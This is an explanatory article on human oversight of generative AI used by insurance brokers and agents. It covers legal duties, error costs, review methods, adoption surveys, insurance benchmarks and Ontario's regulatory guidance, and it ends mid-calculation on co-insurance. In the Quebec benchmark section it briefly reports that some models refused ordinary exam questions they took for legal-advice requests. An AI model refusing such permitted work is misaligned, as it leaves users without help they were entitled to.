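# Human review in insurance broking that uses generative AI

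## Insurance intermediaries, generative models and kinds of human oversight

An insurance intermediary is a broker or agent who advises on, arranges or services insurance, while the insurer carries the risk and pays the claims. In the United States in 2025, independent agents, who sell the policies of several insurers, wrote 87.7% of commercial premiums and 39.5% of personal premiums. These figures come from the agents' trade association, the Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America (the Big "I"), and appear in Insurance Journal's *Big I* (2026).

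Insurance intermediaries spend much of their day reading and writing documents, and generative models do both quickly. These models produce new text or other content, and the ones discussed here are mostly large language models of the kind behind ChatGPT. Brokers and agents now use them to compare policies, draft advice, prepare applications to insurers and answer letters about claims. A mistake in an insurance document can go unnoticed for years because few clients read a policy closely before they have a loss. The most important mistakes are material errors, which are mistakes in model output that could change what the client buys, discloses or receives, and someone has to catch them before the client needs the policy.

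### From first enquiry to claim

Suppose a bakery with one shop wants cover for its building, ovens, stock and staff. A broker asks about the building's construction, the turnover and any past losses, and turns the answers into a submission, the document insurers use to decide whether to quote and at what price. The broker compares the quotes, which come with different policy wordings, explains what each one covers, and may recommend one. When the bakery gives the instruction, the broker binds cover, committing the insurer. If the bakery opens a second shop mid-year, the broker arranges an endorsement, a change to the policy's terms. Much of this happens again at renewal. If an oven catches fire, the broker notifies the insurer, collects invoices and photographs, and argues the bakery's case if the insurer disputes the amount. According to an opinion piece in the trade magazine Carrier Management,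 much of the operational burden of broking comes after binding.

As a rule, a broker acts for the client and an agent acts for the insurer, but the roles can overlap in practice. An American independent agent holds contracts with several insurers and may bind cover for them, while the client thinks of the agent as an adviser. A British broker acts for the client when choosing a policy, but for the insurer when using delegated authority, which is an insurer's written permission for an intermediary to accept risks or settle claims on its behalf. Insurers also commonly pay the broker's commission out of the premium, whoever the broker acts for. An error by the same model can therefore wrong the client in one task and the insurer in another.

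### Advised and non-advised sales

In an advised sale the intermediary makes a personal recommendation, while in a non-advised sale the intermediary supplies information and the client chooses. "Policy A includes flood damage and policy B leaves it out" is information. A coverage recommendation states that a particular policy, limit or extension suits a particular client, as in "Your shop is beside the river, so take policy A." A person trained in the difference can give the information without adding a recommendation. A generative model asked "which one should I buy?" will often make a recommendation unless its designers have prevented that.

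European law imposes duties on sales both with and without advice. Under Article 20 of the EU's Insurance Distribution Directive, the seller must first specify the customer's demands and needs, using information from the customer, and must explain the product comprehensibly and objectively. Any contract the seller proposes must be consistent with those demands and needs. A seller who also gives advice must provide a personalised recommendation explaining why a particular product would best meet them. The directive exempts large commercial risks from these requirements. The UK kept the demands-and-needs duty in chapter 5 of the insurance conduct rules of its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Those rules also require firms to take reasonable care that their advice is suitable for any customer entitled to rely on their judgment.

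Using a model does not shift these duties onto its supplier. In DAC Beachcroft's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Alastair Blundell of the British Insurance Brokers' Association says that in the EU, a broker who uses AI to help form advice remains legally responsible for that advice, and any entity that deploys a chatbot must ensure that it complies with the directive. Blundell wants Britain to adopt the same position. British regulation currently has a gap for tools that no authorised firm runs. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Nikhil Rathi, head of the FCA, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that tools giving general information rather than an individualised recommendation fall outside regulation altogether. This gap does not exempt authorised brokers, because their non-advised sales are still regulated.

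American law starts from a thinner duty and varies by state. In most states an agent must use reasonable care to obtain the cover the client asked for, or tell the client promptly that it is unavailable. The agent ordinarily has no duty to point out that the client asked for too little. New York's highest court applied that rule in *Murphy v. Kuhn* (1997), where a client blamed his agent after a car crash exhausted his liability limit. The court also named three situations that may create a special duty to advise:

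- the client pays the agent for advice, separately from commission on the premium;
- the client and agent discuss a particular question of coverage, and the client relies on the agent's expertise;
- a long course of dealing would put a reasonable agent on notice that the client was seeking and specially relying on advice.

In *Voss v. Netherlands Insurance* (2014) the same court let a client's claim go forward. She said the broker had asked for her sales figures and assured her that a proposed limit for lost business income was enough.

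The second of those situations bears on generative models, though courts have not yet settled how. An agent who once answered "does this cover my van?" with a line and a phone number may now send four confident paragraphs drafted by a model, which looks much more like an interaction on which a client relies. If the paragraphs are wrong and the client sues, the agent can claim on their errors and omissions insurance (called professional indemnity in Britain), which covers professionals' liability for mistakes that cost a client money.

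### How a model comes to state a false policy term

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software selects one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

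Developers set the model's internal numbers by training it to predict enormous amounts of text, then train it further to make its answers more useful and more often correct. The model does not look up the bakery's policy when it writes an answer unless someone builds in that step.

Many British home policies stop covering theft after a house has stood empty for 30 or 60 days. If a broker asks a generative model for a particular client's limit without attaching the policy, the model may well answer 30 or 60, because those figures are common, even if the client's insurer chose 45. The wrong answer would read as smoothly as a correct one, because grammar is regular across millions of documents while the client's limit is specific to one. Current models more often respond with a request for the policy or a refusal, which helps. But a junior colleague who is guessing usually sounds unsure, and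 a model's fluency is still poor evidence that its answer is correct.

Errors of this sort probably cluster around policy terms that are unusual in the market, which are the terms a client most needs to hear about.

The common remedy is retrieval. Software splits the firm's policy documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It converts each question the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the prompt. With the clause about empty houses in the prompt, "45" is by far the most likely continuation. Many models now accept prompts long enough to hold an entire policy, so a firm can skip the search.

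Retrieval supplies facts that the model's training lacked. It also lets the tool cite the clause it used, so that a reviewer can check a page number instead of starting from nothing. Several problems survive it:

- The software may fetch last year's wording, or miss an endorsement that overrides the main text.
- A search by similarity favours passages that resemble the question, while the decisive words may stand elsewhere, in a definition forty pages away or in an exception that restores half of what an exclusion removed.
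- "Nothing in this policy excludes it" is true only if every page bears it out, and a search returns a handful of passages.
- The model can combine the right clauses wrongly.
- No search of a policy will reveal that the bakery has started making deliveries by van.

Pasting in the whole policy helps with the second and third of these, but not with a missing endorsement or a missing van. Carrier Management's piece argues that models built for insurance can do more than general ones, such as flag a missing aggregation clause (the term that settles when several losses count as one). The piece gives no test results to support this and is plainly enthusiastic about the technology.

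### What an error costs, task by task

A Financial Reporter article on mortgage brokers distinguishes between tools that help with administration, tools that inform a recommendation and tools that act with little human intervention. It describes these distinctions as practical, with no formal standing with the FCA. They also apply well to insurance. The table ranges from administration to binding decisions.

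| Task | Example of an error | Who is harmed | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a call for the file | Wrong renewal date | Intermediary first, then the client if cover lapses | Yes, until the date passes |
| Drafting a routine letter | Misstated excess (deductible) | Client | Usually, with a corrected letter |
| Preparing a submission | Omitted past loss | Insurer, which underprices; client, whose later claim may shrink or fail | Yes before a claim, seldom after |
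| Comparing policies and recommending one | Missed exclusion | Client; intermediary, if the client sues | Only until the uninsured loss happens |
| Notifying a claim | Late or misdescribed loss | Client | Sometimes, depending on the wording and the law |
| Binding cover under delegated authority | Risk outside the permitted limits | Insurer; intermediary, which answers to the insurer | Rarely for a loss that has already happened |

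In most rows, the last column depends on timing. A phone call can fix a missed exclusion if someone notices it before a fire, but a bakery owner who learns of it after the fire could lose the business. A model that tidies up the loss history in a submission can also jeopardise a client's claim, even though preparing a submission looks like clerical work. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a business must give the insurer a fair presentation of the risk. If it fails to, even innocently, the insurer may reduce a claim in proportion to the premium it would have charged, or refuse the claim entirely if it would never have offered the policy.

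### Four ways to put a person in the process

Prior review means that a qualified person checks an output before anyone acts on it. It suits coverage recommendations, where an error may be discovered too late to fix. The law firm Husch Blackwell describes a scenario that prior review would guard against, in which an agency licenses a third-party "quoting assistant" and its licensed staff begin to rely on the tool's coverage recommendations without independently checking them. Giles Tagg, a professional indemnity partner at DAC Beachcroft, says it is vital that a person can verify that the AI did what the user asked. To verify a recommendation, the reviewer needs the policy, the client's file and enough time to read both.

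Without those things, prior review becomes nominal review, which is approval by a person who lacks the time, information or authority to disagree. According to Financial Reporter's article, an approval step gives no meaningful protection if a mortgage adviser cannot assess or challenge the output. Even a well-equipped reviewer may accept automated advice when it is wrong, which is known as over-reliance.

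Prior review of every output would take up most of the time the model saves. For routine correspondence, such as letters chasing an invoice on an open claim, a firm can use sample review, in which a person checks a selected share of outputs, usually after use. Suppose a firm sends 1,000 such letters a month, 20 of which contain a material error, and a reviewer reads 100 picked at random. On average, the sample will include two of the letters with errors. If the reviewer's detection rate (the share of material errors that a reviewer finds) is one half, the reviewer will find one, and clients will keep the other 19. Sample review can measure how often the system fails, but it gives any particular client almost no protection, so it suits correspondence where errors can still be put right later.

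An escalation trigger is a condition, set in advance, that passes a case from the system to a person. For example, a firm whose chatbot takes first reports of claims might set triggers for an injury, a solicitor's letter or the question "am I covered?". According to The Paypers, the FCA's October 2026 examples of good practice include a firm whose chatbot uses a live list of vulnerability signals to flag customers who may need a human adviser. Triggers catch only the cases that somebody anticipated. They are more reliable when ordinary software can test them (a sum above a limit, a missing document), because a trigger based on the model's own estimate of its confidence relies on the component whose errors it should catch.

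With outcome monitoring, the firm tracks changes in complaints, corrections, refused claims and notices to its errors and omissions insurer after the model is used. Submissions give quick feedback because insurers write back when something is missing. Carrier Management's piece reports that in some early deployments teams saw 30% to 50% fewer such queries. The number of queries is worth tracking, but it measures how complete a submission looks. A neat submission that omits a past loss may draw no query, so the firm would also need to compare some submissions with the client's file. Feedback on coverage recommendations is slower because it comes when clients claim, perhaps years later and after the firm has replaced the model.

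### How many intermediaries use these models

In the United States, 46% of independent agencies use AI, up from 15% in 2024, according to the Big "I"'s 2026 Agency Universe Study, as summarised in *Independent Agencies Total About 37,000 in 2026, a Decrease from 2024* (Wells, 2026). They use it for marketing content (49%), but also to analyse coverage forms (43%) and review contracts (35%), where a material error can affect a client's cover. These three percentages are presumably shares of the agencies that use AI.

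Surveys of individuals show higher AI use. In a 2026 survey of nearly 1,200 agency principals and staff by the insurer Liberty Mutual, 65% had used AI at work at least a few times in the past year, up from 37% a year earlier. Weekly use rose from 18% to 41%. Only 14% said their agency had implemented an AI tool, and 18% said it had a well-defined AI policy, according to IA Magazine's *Agents Using AI Save 4 Hours a Week, Says Liberty Mutual Study*. Much of the use therefore involves tools that the firm never chose, and a principal who does not know about a tool can hardly arrange a review of its output. IA Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Independent Agents Plan to Increase AI Use This Year* reports a similar pattern in a separate Big "I" survey, in which 45% of respondents used ChatGPT or another large language model and about 21% used policy comparison tools, while more than 55% of agencies had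 no written AI policy.

There are fewer British figures for intermediaries. The insurer RSA surveyed 200 of them and found that 80% used AI in their daily workflows, but 48% of those users did so only occasionally. About 42% of respondents were therefore more than occasional users, which seems inconsistent with the Insurance Age headline *Majority of brokers using AI on a daily basis*.

The best-known British survey, by the Bank of England and the FCA, covers all financial services, and its headline results do not show insurance intermediaries separately. In the 2026 edition, 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI, and generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The previous edition, the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), put AI use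 at 75% and foundation models (the broad class that includes large language models) at 17% of use cases. Legal 500 advises caution in comparing the two editions, because the respondents and the questions changed, and most of the detailed findings rest on 105 fuller responses.

Two of those findings probably apply to a brokerage that buys its tools from a vendor. Of the firms that responded, 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they built themselves. Only 24% did for systems they bought, where most relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. Human approval and other checks before launch were widespread, but Lewis Silkin reports that ongoing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common.

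## How accurate the models are: an assistant for insurance agents and an insurance benchmark

A brokerage that relies on a vendor's assurances should find out which task the vendor's accuracy figure applies to, because a model can be very good at finding a policy limit and poor at judging whether it is enough. Anyone can check the bakery's limit for lost business income by opening the policy record. Whether that limit is enough depends on the bakery's sales, how long a rebuild would take and how much risk the owner can bear, and much of that isn't in any policy document.

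### Axlerod, a chatbot for independent agents

Bradley, Hastings and Ahmed (2026), in *Introducing Axlerod*, describe a prototype chatbot they built with Safety Insurance, an insurer that operates in Massachusetts, Maine and New Hampshire. It is built into the web application where agents already look up Safety's clients. A large language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handles the conversation and can call three functions. One finds a policy from a name or address, another fetches a policy's details from its number, and the third searches about 400 MB of company manuals and standard insurance documents. The policy database holds about 730,000 policies, with their limits, insured vehicles, billing plans and claims.

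When an agent asks for a client's car policy number, the application sends the question to the model with a description of the three functions. The model returns a structured request to search for the client's name, the application runs the search, and the model writes an answer from the results. If the search finds more than five policies, Axlerod prompts the agent for another detail. In Bradley and colleagues' example, the agent adds that the client is in Fall River, gets the number, and then asks which bill plan "that policy" is on. Axlerod looks up the plan without prompting the agent for the number.

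The number comes from a database, but the model can still search for the wrong thing, pick the wrong result or misread the right one.

Bradley and colleagues tested Axlerod by drawing active policies at random, asking it about each one in several styles of English, and comparing its answers with the known facts. Axlerod answered 1,118 of 1,200 queries correctly (about 93%). In a separate timing test, two users looked up the same sorts of facts with and without Axlerod.

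| What the agent wants to know | Correct answers | Seconds without Axlerod | Seconds with Axlerod |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policyholder's policy number | 80.7% | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Whether the policy is on automatic payment | 99.0% | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Which vehicles the policy covers | 93.7% | 14.0 | 5.1 |
| The bill plan | 99.3% | 5.3 | 4.9 |

The percentages are consistent with 300 queries of each type, in which case 58 of the 82 errors involved policy numbers. Most of those errors came from common names. The accuracy figure does not separate two different failures. If Axlerod asked for a street address when it should have found the policy, the agent lost a few seconds, but if it returned the policy of another client with the same name, the agent might read the wrong client's details to a caller.

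Errors also add up over a conversation. An agent who starts from a name and then asks about vehicles needs two correct answers. If the errors are independent, both answers are correct about 0.807 × 0.937 = 76% of the time, unless the agent notices the wrong policy between the two questions.

The time savings are less impressive than they look. Bradley and colleagues report an average saving of 2.42 seconds, from 7.55 to 5.13. But the four times in their table average 8.08 seconds without Axlerod, so the saving should be nearer 2.95. About three-quarters of it comes from the vehicle question, which takes the user through several screens without Axlerod. The test had two users, so these figures are imprecise. Timing also stopped once the user found the answer, so the figures exclude the time an agent would spend opening the policy to confirm it, which requires much of the old search.

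The four questions put to Axlerod all test retrieval. None concerns an exclusion, a limit or whether a client has enough cover, although the database includes limits. Bradley and colleagues report no accuracy figure for the document search, which would handle questions about policy wording. They argue that a chatbot is safer when used by an agent than by a consumer, because agents can interpret policy language and recognise an invented answer. That seems plausible for a list of vehicles, but their test did not measure how often agents catch a wrong answer, and they leave wider trials with practising agents to future work.

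Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model. A newer one would probably misread fewer vehicle lists, but it would still have to ask which of two people with the same name the agent means.

### Two exams for insurance models

Exam questions cover more of insurance than lookups do. *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, November 2025) introduced CUFEInse, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with agreed answers) from China's Central University of Finance and Economics. Its 14,430 questions include single-choice, multiple-choice, true-or-false and short-answer questions, and tasks in planning, retrieval and extracting labels from text. Software scored the closed questions by matching answers and the open ones by keywords and logical completeness. Two experts reviewed the kinds of question on which the software erred too often.

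The benchmark compared eleven models, eight general and three trained for finance or insurance. The overall score gives the five areas equal weight. Finix-S1, an insurance model from the Chinese company Ant Group, came first with 89.51 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 85.11. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 79.71.

| Area | Questions | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance theory | 5,254 | 88.00 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 66.77 (Fin-R1) |
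| Understanding of the industry | 4,448 | 92.47 (Finix-S1) | 74.76 (Fin-R1) |
| Safety and compliance | 1,331 | 86.78 (Finix-S1) | 65.63 (Qwen3-32B, reasoning version) |
| Assistant work, such as comparing products and deciding claims | 2,081 | 86.86 (Finix-S1) | 66.52 (Fin-R1) |
| Logical rigour, including calculation and reading clauses | 1,316 | 96.15 (Finix-S1) | 82.16 (Fin-R1) |

Zhou and colleagues name three common weaknesses that the area scores don't show. The largest was in actuarial calculation, which means working out premiums and the reserves an insurer must hold. Most models scored below 40 on it, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80. GPT-4o scored 29.83, compared with 72.42 for theory as a whole. Working through intermediate steps before answering helped. The reasoning version of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 53.79, while the ordinary version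 scored 37.01.

Few brokers calculate reserves, but many write marketing copy, which was the models' next weakness. The best model scored 83.18 on writing copy that complies with the rules, and the worst scored 46.83. Models claimed that a policy pays on diagnosis without mentioning its exclusions, or promised a minimum interest rate that the rules forbid advertising. If a client buys a policy because of such a claim, the error is material, even if the firm classed the task as marketing.

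The last weakness was in underwriting and claims reasoning that takes several steps, and a broker choosing a tool by its overall score would not see it. For example, a model might have to work out from a client's declared high blood pressure and an insurer's acceptance rules whether the insurer would offer cover. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 60.49 on these decisions, although it had the second-highest score for assistant work as a whole, 85.52. The general models also averaged only 60.1 on working out what an insurer is liable for under a policy. They confused critical illness insurance, which typically pays a lump sum on diagnosis, with medical insurance, which pays for treatment.

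*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Quebec Insurance* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2026) used questions closer to an intermediary's own training. It tested 51 models on 807 multiple-choice questions from the printed handbooks that prepare candidates for Quebec's licensing exams. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 78.68% when it could draw on retrieved documents and 76.13% when it could not. Random guessing scores about 25%.

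Retrieval had uneven effects. It raised one DeepSeek model from 36.30% to 71.77% and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74.65% to 14.06%. Beauchemin and Khoury attribute much of that drop to format. Gemini often wrote a long explanation where the scoring software accepted only a letter, and some other models refused to answer questions they treated as requests for legal advice. The 14% score is therefore a poor measure of Gemini's insurance knowledge. But adding documents to a working tool can break it, so a firm should retest after any such change.

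GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all have successors, and these results cannot show which weaknesses remain in the newer models. *INS-ActBench* (2026), published in July, partly answers this for actuarial work. It compared nine models with human experts and found that the models were strong on standard calculations but still trailed the experts on long case studies and on work with spreadsheets and code. It is not known whether current models still write misleading insurance advertisements.

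### Newer models on claims and exclusions

*InsClaimBench* (2026), from researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, tests how well much newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, reason about claims. Insurers decide claims, but a broker who advises a client whether to claim, or who disputes a refusal, has to work through the same steps. The benchmark has 3,780 invented claim files for car, property and health insurance. Each file breaks down into an average of about 23 true-or-false questions, such as whether the client disclosed a fact honestly.

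GPT-5.6 Sol answered 95.48% of those single questions correctly. It got every question right in only 36.90% of the files. Simple multiplication predicts almost exactly that: if errors fall independently, a file with 23 questions comes out wholly right

0.9548²³ ≈ 0.35

or 35% of the time. When the researchers asked separately whether the insurer should pay, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 80.05% of files, and in 69.72% it got both the decision and the amount right.

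In nearly half the files (48.20%), it made the correct decision on payment but got at least one of the underlying questions wrong. A reviewer who looks only at the decision would approve all of these. Approving them may do no harm inside a claims department, but a broker has to give the client reasons. A client who hears the wrong reason for a refusal may drop a good argument or pursue a hopeless one.

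One question in the property files is whether an expense falls under an exclusion in the contract. Brokers often answer this question for clients. GPT-5.6 Sol was 95% accurate overall, but it got this question wrong in 44% of the files where it arose, which is only slightly better than chance.

The researchers also changed single facts in the files and gave the models each new version as a new case. They divided each decision into three judgments: whether the contract and claimant qualify, what caused the loss, and whether the policy covers it. When a changed fact should have reversed a judgment that a model had got right on the original file, the six models got the new version wrong 29% to 40% of the time. Clients correct their accounts of a loss quite often, and a letter redrafted with the new date or cause needs the same check as the first draft.

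Four claims experts reviewed a sample of the files and made the right payment decision 96.79% of the time. They had some advantage over the models, because they could see the rules throughout, while the models received only the claim file when deciding on payment. *InsClaimBench* also reports that the experts answered 93.99% of individual questions correctly and got every question right in 92.46% of files. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, because both can hold only if the experts got about four-fifths of the questions wrong in the few files where they made any mistake.

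Results may be worse in practice because the claim files, which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, have fewer missing or contradictory documents than real ones. But they may also be better, because OpenAI now has a stronger model than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Exclusions are hard partly because they have exceptions, which have exceptions of their own. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests models on a wording based on London-market clauses for large construction projects. If a builder breaks through a sound wall to reach a faulty pipe joint, the wording never covers the cost of fixing the joint. It covers sound property that the failure damages, such as a flooded floor, but excludes property that the builder damages only to reach the defect, such as the wall. On projects worth £100 million or more, the wall is covered unless the fault lay in the design. On projects worth £500 million or more, the wall is covered even if the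 fault lay in the design.

The owner of a £300 million hospital can therefore claim for the wall if a plumber fitted the joint badly, but not if an engineer specified the wrong joint. A model that stops one exception too early gives the opposite answer and can cite a genuine clause in support. Checking that the cited clause exists will not catch this error, so the reviewer also has to read the wording that follows it.

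Some policy wordings have no single correct reading. *Thomson* (2026) describes a 138-question test from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, in which the model reads a policy and a claim and answers "yes", "no" or "it's ambiguous". Crowd workers voted on each claim, and where they disagreed strongly, "it's ambiguous" counts as correct. Because the voters were laypeople, the test is a poor guide to what a court would decide. But it does reward models for recognising ambiguity, which is useful because a client with an ambiguous exclusion needs a warning, or a letter asking the insurer to confirm cover, and would get neither if the model answered with a confident "yes".

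*A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) comes closer to the question of adequate cover, because it tests whether models can tell which of several life insurance contracts apply to a given event. Claude, Anthropic's model, recognised that one scenario made sense only for a policy on two joint lives. Gemini and ChatGPT often cited phrases such as "term life insurance" from contracts to which the scenario did not apply. A broker would still have to work out how much cover a particular family needs, even if a model scored perfectly.

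The newest models get the best results. *How well does AI handle insurance tasks?* (Coverage Cat, November 2026) reports a test by a company in the insurance trade. In 48 of the test's fictional tasks, a model had to find missing facts, compare quotes, reject any cheaper offer whose conditions the customer did not meet, and submit an application only with consent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 48, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 47. None of the original nine models submitted an application without consent.

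Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed only 33 of the 48, although every value it entered was correct. It again failed because of format. In a rerun with clearer instructions for the final answer, its passes rose from 64 to 95 out of 96 attempts.

These scores are impressive, but the test conditions were fairly favorable. An AI system wrote the tasks and the answer keys, no independent insurance expert has reviewed them, and all the tasks come from eight templates. A model could also pass 48 tasks and still have a meaningful error rate. A tool that fails one task in 20 would pass 48 independent tasks in a row about 9% of the time, and tasks that share templates provide less evidence than independent ones. Coverage Cat warns that a perfect score means only that it observed no failures. It is unknown how GPT-6 Astra would do on the exclusion question that GPT-5.6 Sol often got wrong.

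### Two tools that are both 95% accurate

Suppose a brokerage has one tool that finds policy numbers and another that reads exclusions, each 95% accurate, and staff put 1,000 questions a month to each. Both tools give 50 wrong answers. What those answers cost depends on several other quantities:

expected cost = questions × error rate × share of errors missed × chance that a missed error matters × cost when it does

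A wrong policy number usually brings up the wrong name and address, so staff notice the error. If they miss 10% of the errors, or five a month, and each one costs £40 to correct, the missed errors cost £200 a month.

A wrong answer about an exclusion looks just like a right one until someone reads the policy wording. If staff miss 80% of these errors, 40 clients are left misinformed. If one in a hundred of those clients later has the loss in question, at £50,000 per loss, the expected cost is 40 × 0.01 × £50,000 = £20,000, a hundred times as much. All these inputs are invented, and a firm would have to estimate its own. Benchmarks are designed to measure only one of them, the error rate.

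An accuracy of 95% also doesn't mean the same thing for both tools. If 19 in 20 of the losses that clients ask about are covered, a tool that always answers "covered" is 95% accurate but misses every exclusion. A broker should ask the vendor how often the tool finds an exclusion that applies, and how often it cites one that doesn't.

On these numbers, the policy-number tool hardly needs review. It should display the client's name and address beside the number, and staff should confirm both before they cancel or change anything. With the exclusion tool, the expected cost of errors is £20 per question. A 15-minute prior review costs £10 and catches four-fifths of the remaining errors, which saves £16, or £6 after the cost of the review.

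At 99% accuracy, the same review would save only £3.20 on average, less than it costs. But the £50,000 loss would still fall on one client, who may be unable to absorb it, and the errors would probably still cluster in unusual clauses. A firm with a tool that accurate could reasonably stop reviewing every answer and spend its reviewers' time on those clauses.

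## Coverage recommendations: Ontario's rule that a licensed broker reviews the output

The Registered Insurance Brokers of Ontario (RIBO), which licenses the province's property and casualty brokers, issued guidance on AI in late May 2025. Under that guidance, a licensed broker should oversee anything an AI tool generates or alters before a client sees it. Ontario brokers therefore have less freedom to stop reviewing every answer, even when a tool is accurate enough to justify stopping on cost alone.

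### What the guidance requires

RIBO's expectations depend partly on who sees the output first, according to the Insurance Institute's *Are brokers legally responsible if AI spits out bad information to clients* (2025). A letter recommending cover reaches the broker first, so a licensed member can check it before the client sees it. When a chatbot or online quote engine answers the customer directly, the brokerage must be open with the public about using the tool, and at least one licensed broker should monitor it closely to answer coverage questions and correct misleading results.

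"Oversee" is looser than "review", since a broker who samples a tenth of the letters could claim to oversee all of them. *The Broker, The Bot, And The Blame* (Da Costa, 2026) recommends a stricter internal policy under which professionals review all AI outputs before sharing them with clients. Even the looser standard is hard to apply to online quote engines. RIBO defines a quote as the broker's formal recommendation of one or more policies, with a price, so quotes produced by a generative model count as the broker's recommendations even when no broker reads them first.

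The force of the guidance, which is not itself a regulation, comes mostly from duties that brokers already have. According to Da Costa, RIBO uses it to remind brokers to meet the standards in its *Code of Conduct Handbook* (2024) when they use AI. Those standards include competence, integrity and acting in the client's best interests. The code of conduct is binding and forms part of Regulation 991, and FSRA, Ontario's financial services regulator, reminds RIBO's licensees that they must comply with it. If a broker sent out an AI-generated recommendation without reading it and it was wrong, RIBO could probably treat that as a failure of competence and cite the guidance as evidence of what competence requires. RIBO does enforce its guidance. In July 2024, for example, it told brokers that it would begin enforcing its guidance on mandatory disclosures that October (RIBO, 2024).

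The AI guidance was still current when Da Costa wrote in February 2026, and RIBO has published related rules. In November 2025, RIBO proposed changes to make supervision of brokers more effective, according to LaPalme, Coggin and Collins-Swartz's *RIBO proposes updated supervision framework for insurance brokers* (2025). In June 2026, it issued Guidance 006, on online conduct. According to BLG's *Online reviews, real risks* (2026), this guidance makes brokers responsible for content that third parties generate on their behalf, and moves quotes and advice from social media to approved business channels.

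### Why the duty falls on the broker

Before issuing the AI guidance, RIBO commissioned a study from the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy. The study, *Research Scan on AI in Property & Casualty Insurance* (2024), drew on about 25 documents, interviews with four Canadian brokers and some further interviews by RIBO, so it is thin evidence of what brokers do. It found that brokers used AI mainly for back-office work and marketing. Some have since gone further. A BOXX Insurance survey of 92 Ontario brokers, reported in Canadian Underwriter, found that brokers use AI as a core capability when placing cyber and technology cover.

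The study is more useful on enforcement. Its researchers expected brokers to buy AI tools because few brokerages are large enough to build their own. They did not think a broker could feasibly understand how a vendor trains its model, and they thought it inappropriate to expect small brokers to investigate vendors extensively. RIBO was not well placed to investigate vendors either, because it had no experts who could examine a model and apparently lacked the legal authority.

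That leaves the licensed broker as the person RIBO can discipline. Giving the broker this duty is also fairly practical, because even a broker in a five-person firm can compare a recommendation with the policy and the client's file without being able to inspect training data.

RIBO's guidance leaves open who pays if a recommendation is wrong. Jaime Cardy, a lawyer at Dentons, expects liability to rest with brokers, but she was reasoning from cases outside insurance. Da Costa says Canadian law has not settled the question and thinks vendors may be liable if they break their contracts with brokerages.

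### Other provinces and the United States

Manitoba's regulator gives firms more discretion than Ontario's does. The Insurance Council of Manitoba's *Navigating AI Responsibly in Manitoba's Insurance Sector* (2025) suggests that firms consider an internal policy that includes procedures for reviewing AI outputs.

Quebec has gone further than Ontario. Its financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, published a guideline in April 2026 that takes effect on May 1, 2027. Institutions must list their AI systems, rate the risk of each and apply stricter controls to the riskier ones. Individual brokers and agents must still validate what the systems produce. According to the Chambre de l'assurance's *AI in Insurance* (2026), they remain personally responsible for AI-generated communications and must review them before sending.

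The two provinces also differ on disclosure. RIBO's transparency rule concerns tools that customers use themselves, so it probably doesn't require a broker to tell the bakery's owner that a model drafted a letter. In Quebec, any content generated with AI's help will have to carry a notice.

In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners issued a model bulletin on AI in 2023, but it is addressed to insurers. Agents look more to their trade associations and their errors and omissions insurers for advice. Associations such as the Big "I" can recommend that members adopt a written AI policy but cannot suspend the licence of an agent who doesn't.

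An errors and omissions insurer has more leverage, because it pays for the mistakes and can raise the price of cover or refuse to renew it. One such insurer, Utica National, tells agents that a chatbot should not do anything a person would need a licence to do. Its *AI Chatbots in Insurance Agencies* lets chatbots answer billing questions and define insurance terms, but leaves coverage recommendations and the interpretation of policy language to a licensed agent. RIBO is more permissive about tools and relies more on supervision. The two positions are close, though, when a model drafts a letter and a broker sends it, because the licensed person still makes the recommendation.

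### A model drafts the bakery's recommendation

Suppose the bakery is in Ontario, and its broker gives a model the owner's emails, a transcript of a phone call, last year's policy and three quotes. The model drafts a letter recommending one of the quotes.

When gathering facts, the model can complete most of the application, list the questions the owner hasn't answered, and flag that the email and the call give different floor areas. But the transcript won't include a van if nobody asked about deliveries, so the broker has to ask about them.

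In *Fine's Flowers v. General Accident* (1977), the Ontario Court of Appeal found an insurance agent liable after a greenhouse business lost its plants to frost. A water pump had worn out, and the business's policy did not cover wear and tear. The court reasoned that a client who relies on an agent for full protection can expect the agent to learn about the business, assess its foreseeable risks and insure against them. That duty is heavier than the one under New York's ordinary rule in *Murphy v. Kuhn*.

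The broker also has to compare the application with the owner's words, because a summary can leave out the owner's uncertainty. "I think they redid the wiring before we bought the place" may become "wiring updated". Under the statutory conditions in Ontario fire policies, a material misrepresentation can void the cover on the property concerned.

**Valuation.** The bakery's ovens, mixers and refrigerators cost $300,000 six years ago. The model finds that figure in the accounts and uses it as the limit. If prices have risen by 5% a year, replacing everything would now cost

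$300,000 × 1.05⁶ ≈ $402,000

or about $400,000. The equipment is therefore insured for three-quarters of its value, and many property policies penalise that through an average clause, which Canadian policies usually call a co-insurance clause. It reduces even a small claim in proportion to the shortfall:

payment = loss × amount insured ÷ amount the clause requires

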